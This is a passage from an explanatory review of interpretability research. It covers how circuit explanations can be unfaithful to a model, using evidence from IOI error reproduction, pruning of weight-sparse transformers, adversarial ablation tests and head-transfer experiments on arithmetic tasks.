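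Some of the model's errors depend on the object in the sentence. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". They replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would read if the object were "snack". The extended circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

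The object therefore affects how the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, an effect that the three-step account of IOI omits. Other errors involve five heads in the first layer, which alter the representation of the correct name before later heads attend to it. Restoring this change only in the name movers' keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Much of this missing computation acts through heads that were already in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues reproduced 120 of the 137 errors by feeding the extended circuit's altered S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers. The original description of these heads was incomplete, although the circuit recovered 95.6 per cent of the logit difference without the missing inputs.

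Checking whether the model still makes the same mistakes could also help when replacing a single head. If a head matters mainly on rare errors, replacing it would hardly change the average logit difference, so the head would look unnecessary, but this check would reveal the loss. As Zhang and colleagues point out, agreement on errors is necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason. They also traced the causes in only one circuit.

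### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits can also misdescribe how a model gets its answers right. This is a particular concern when researchers search for the smallest circuit that can do a task, as Gao and colleagues did in November 2025 with their weight-sparse transformers. These models have few connections between components, which should make their circuits easier to follow. A node in these circuits is much smaller than a head, and may be one neuron or one channel of a head's query, key or value.

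Gao and colleagues learned which nodes to keep by minimising the circuit's loss on a task plus a penalty for each node kept, with all other nodes fixed at their mean activations.

Their further check, removing the circuit to see whether performance collapses, can reveal other mechanisms that a recovery score doesn't show. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons each reproduced the full model's probability for the target word almost exactly on average, and removing a circuit typically cut that probability to about 12 per cent of its original value. But for some prompts, much of the probability remained after the removal of a small circuit that had reproduced the prediction, so the model must have had other ways of predicting the same word.

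Gao and colleagues also tested some of their explanations on the unpruned model. In a circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark, one attention query appeared to be constant. Fixing it at a constant value across the training distribution raised the model's loss by only 0.000026 per token, which supports a simpler description of that head. Another circuit tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal over the text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause an error, and the unpruned model did make that error. These checks are useful because the pruning loss measures how well a circuit does a task, not how closely it follows the model.

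### Good answers by another route

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced much of this work and then looked for ways pruning could mislead. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their means, because this usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss.

Drori pruned a model for a task that makes no sense. The circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", or with "when" if the name was female. About 30 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the target word. The real task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

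The full model presumably doesn't complete sentences this way, so the nonsense circuit explains nothing about its normal behaviour. Comparing the circuit's output with the model's would reveal this, but the task loss alone does not. A nonsense task is also a useful baseline, because a circuit for a real task is more convincing if it is much smaller than one for a nonsense task.

Another circuit is especially relevant to attention-free replacement. The pronoun circuit used one attention head, which in the original model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so its attention became uniform. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If v(s) is what the head would write from position s, its output was

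(1/t) Σ v(s) ≈ v(name) / t.

The head read every position equally, but only the name contributed much.

The pruned circuit could achieve low loss with uniform attention even if the original head needed its attention pattern, because pruning also removed the value nodes that respond to other words. Uniform attention would otherwise mix in those nodes' contributions. Drori argues that the original model could not have relied on uniform attention in this way. A better test would give the head uniform attention in the unpruned model, where all its value nodes are present. If performance fell, the pruned circuit's low loss would not be evidence that the attention pattern was unnecessary.

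Pruning can also change what the remaining nodes do. One node responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Drori found these changes by comparing each node's activations in the original and pruned models on the same text, which needs only one extra run of the original model.

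The same kind of distortion can arise when researchers replace parts of a model with a simpler trained network. A cross-layer transcoder does this for MLPs, using sparse features that can each write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known mechanism, that such a transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones.

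### Two rules for one set of prompts

Drori also pruned models on a simplified version of IOI, in which a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". In every training prompt, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, which is the right rule, or the one opposite to the second name's gender.

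These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, one full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on prompts with opposite genders. Drori concludes that the model must have used the right rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached a low loss on the original kind of prompt. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they used the wrong rule. The repeated runs showed that which rule a circuit used depended partly on chance.

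Layer normalisation also raised the recovery of some circuits, because pruning shrank the residual stream and therefore the number that layer normalisation divides by. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.1 towards the correct answer and the final layer normalisation divides the total by 10, giving 0.2. If pruning leaves four of those nodes, they add only 0.4, but the result is still 0.2 if the divisor falls to 2. With the original divisor, it would be 0.04.

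Drori tested this by making the pruned model use the full model's divisors. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Using these divisors improved results on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in a smaller one, so the change removes one way for an unfaithful circuit to score well without making circuits faithful in general.

Drori mostly used zeroing, so these tests are not direct evidence that the published circuits of Gao and colleagues have the same faults. Drori later thought that using mean activations instead might have produced more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, since their own group had generally found the opposite. Drori limits the criticism to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training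 is useful.

One commenter raised a more general objection to Drori's citation of earlier work in which masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. The commenter compared this to finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of random metal, which would not prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The commenter had taken the cited result to be the lottery ticket hypothesis, and withdrew the objection after a reply explained that the hypothesis concerns parts of a network that researchers go on to train. The networks in the work Drori cited performed well with masking alone, without training their weights.

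### Removals that cancel

Another commenter had seen similar problems while pruning other graphs of a model's computation. If a researcher can remove many components at once, the search may find a set whose effects cancel. Suppose that component A adds 2 to the logit difference and component B subtracts 2, and that neither is in the circuit:

| Components removed | Logit difference | Raw recovery |
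|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 100% |
| A and B | 3.5 | 100% |
| Only A | 1.5 | 43% |
| Only B | 5.5 | 157% |

The usual test removes both A and B and gives the circuit a perfect score, although the model's output depends heavily on each of them. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to remove in order to maximise the loss. The adversary would remove A and leave B, which would expose the omission. The commenter added that this removes the need to impose the original layer-normalisation divisors, presumably because the adversary can leave enough components in place to keep the residual stream close to its usual size.

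*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a method for splitting a model's weight matrices into simple parts. For each token, a second network estimates how important each part is on a scale from 0 to 1. The test can then multiply each part by any number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays unchanged and one with importance 0 can be partly or completely removed. The method tries random multipliers and also uses gradient ascent to find ones that push the output as far as possible from the original.

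In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use mattered at each token position. The team's announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that using an adversary seemed important for identifying which parts mattered to an output. They think this casts some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, which don't use one.

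Their own decomposition withstands only a limited attack. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model as the adversary takes more steps to choose what to remove:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, zeroing all the model's weight matrices gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance may not be desirable. According to the commenter who proposed the test, this is because a strong adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. To prevent this, the commenter's group makes the adversary use the same pattern of removals for a whole batch of inputs. The score therefore depends on how much freedom the adversary has, and researchers should report that with the score.

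### Heads that repair one prompt but do not change another

Even a recovery of 100 per cent on the original prompt may not show what information a head carries. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence about a head: whether removing it damages a behaviour, whether a simple classifier can read the task from its activations, whether restoring the activations repairs the damage, and whether the activations carry the computation to another prompt. Several heads passed the first three tests and failed the last, including the clock-time head described earlier, whose activation did not turn subtraction into addition.

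Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The repair score is the share of the damage from zeroing a head that restoring its normal activation undid. This is a recovery ratio with the zeroed head as the baseline. The transfer score is the change in the log probability of one prompt's answer when Quirke copied that prompt's activation into a similar prompt asking for a different computation.

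| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log probability of the transferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five heads together | 98% | −0.006 |

These heads repaired nearly all the damage in their own prompts but did not make the model perform the other computation. In Mistral's comparison task, moving the activations changed the scores, but control activations changed them by similar amounts. That suggests the change came from the other prompt's content in general rather than from a specific instruction such as "find the largest".

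The useful part of a head's output might be the choice of computation, the numbers in the question, or something that later heads need on every prompt. Restoring the head in the same prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities because it restores everything the head normally writes there. Moving the head's activation to another prompt separates them if the controls include prompts with the same computation and prompts with the same answer.

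However, a head may carry the information even if the transfer fails, because the second prompt still specifies its own task and other components may outweigh the transferred head. Quirke found this kind of limit with a function vector, an activation known to make a model perform a task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task.

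Quirke also trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract. In one run, the model developed a compact signal for the operation, and adding that signal changed the operation in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control. The method can therefore override an instruction in principle, but Quirke has not shown that it would detect such a signal in the attention heads of a large model.

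The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task. Quirke concludes that the tested heads did not transfer a computation under these conditions, but leaves open whether other heads, MLPs or larger groups of components could.
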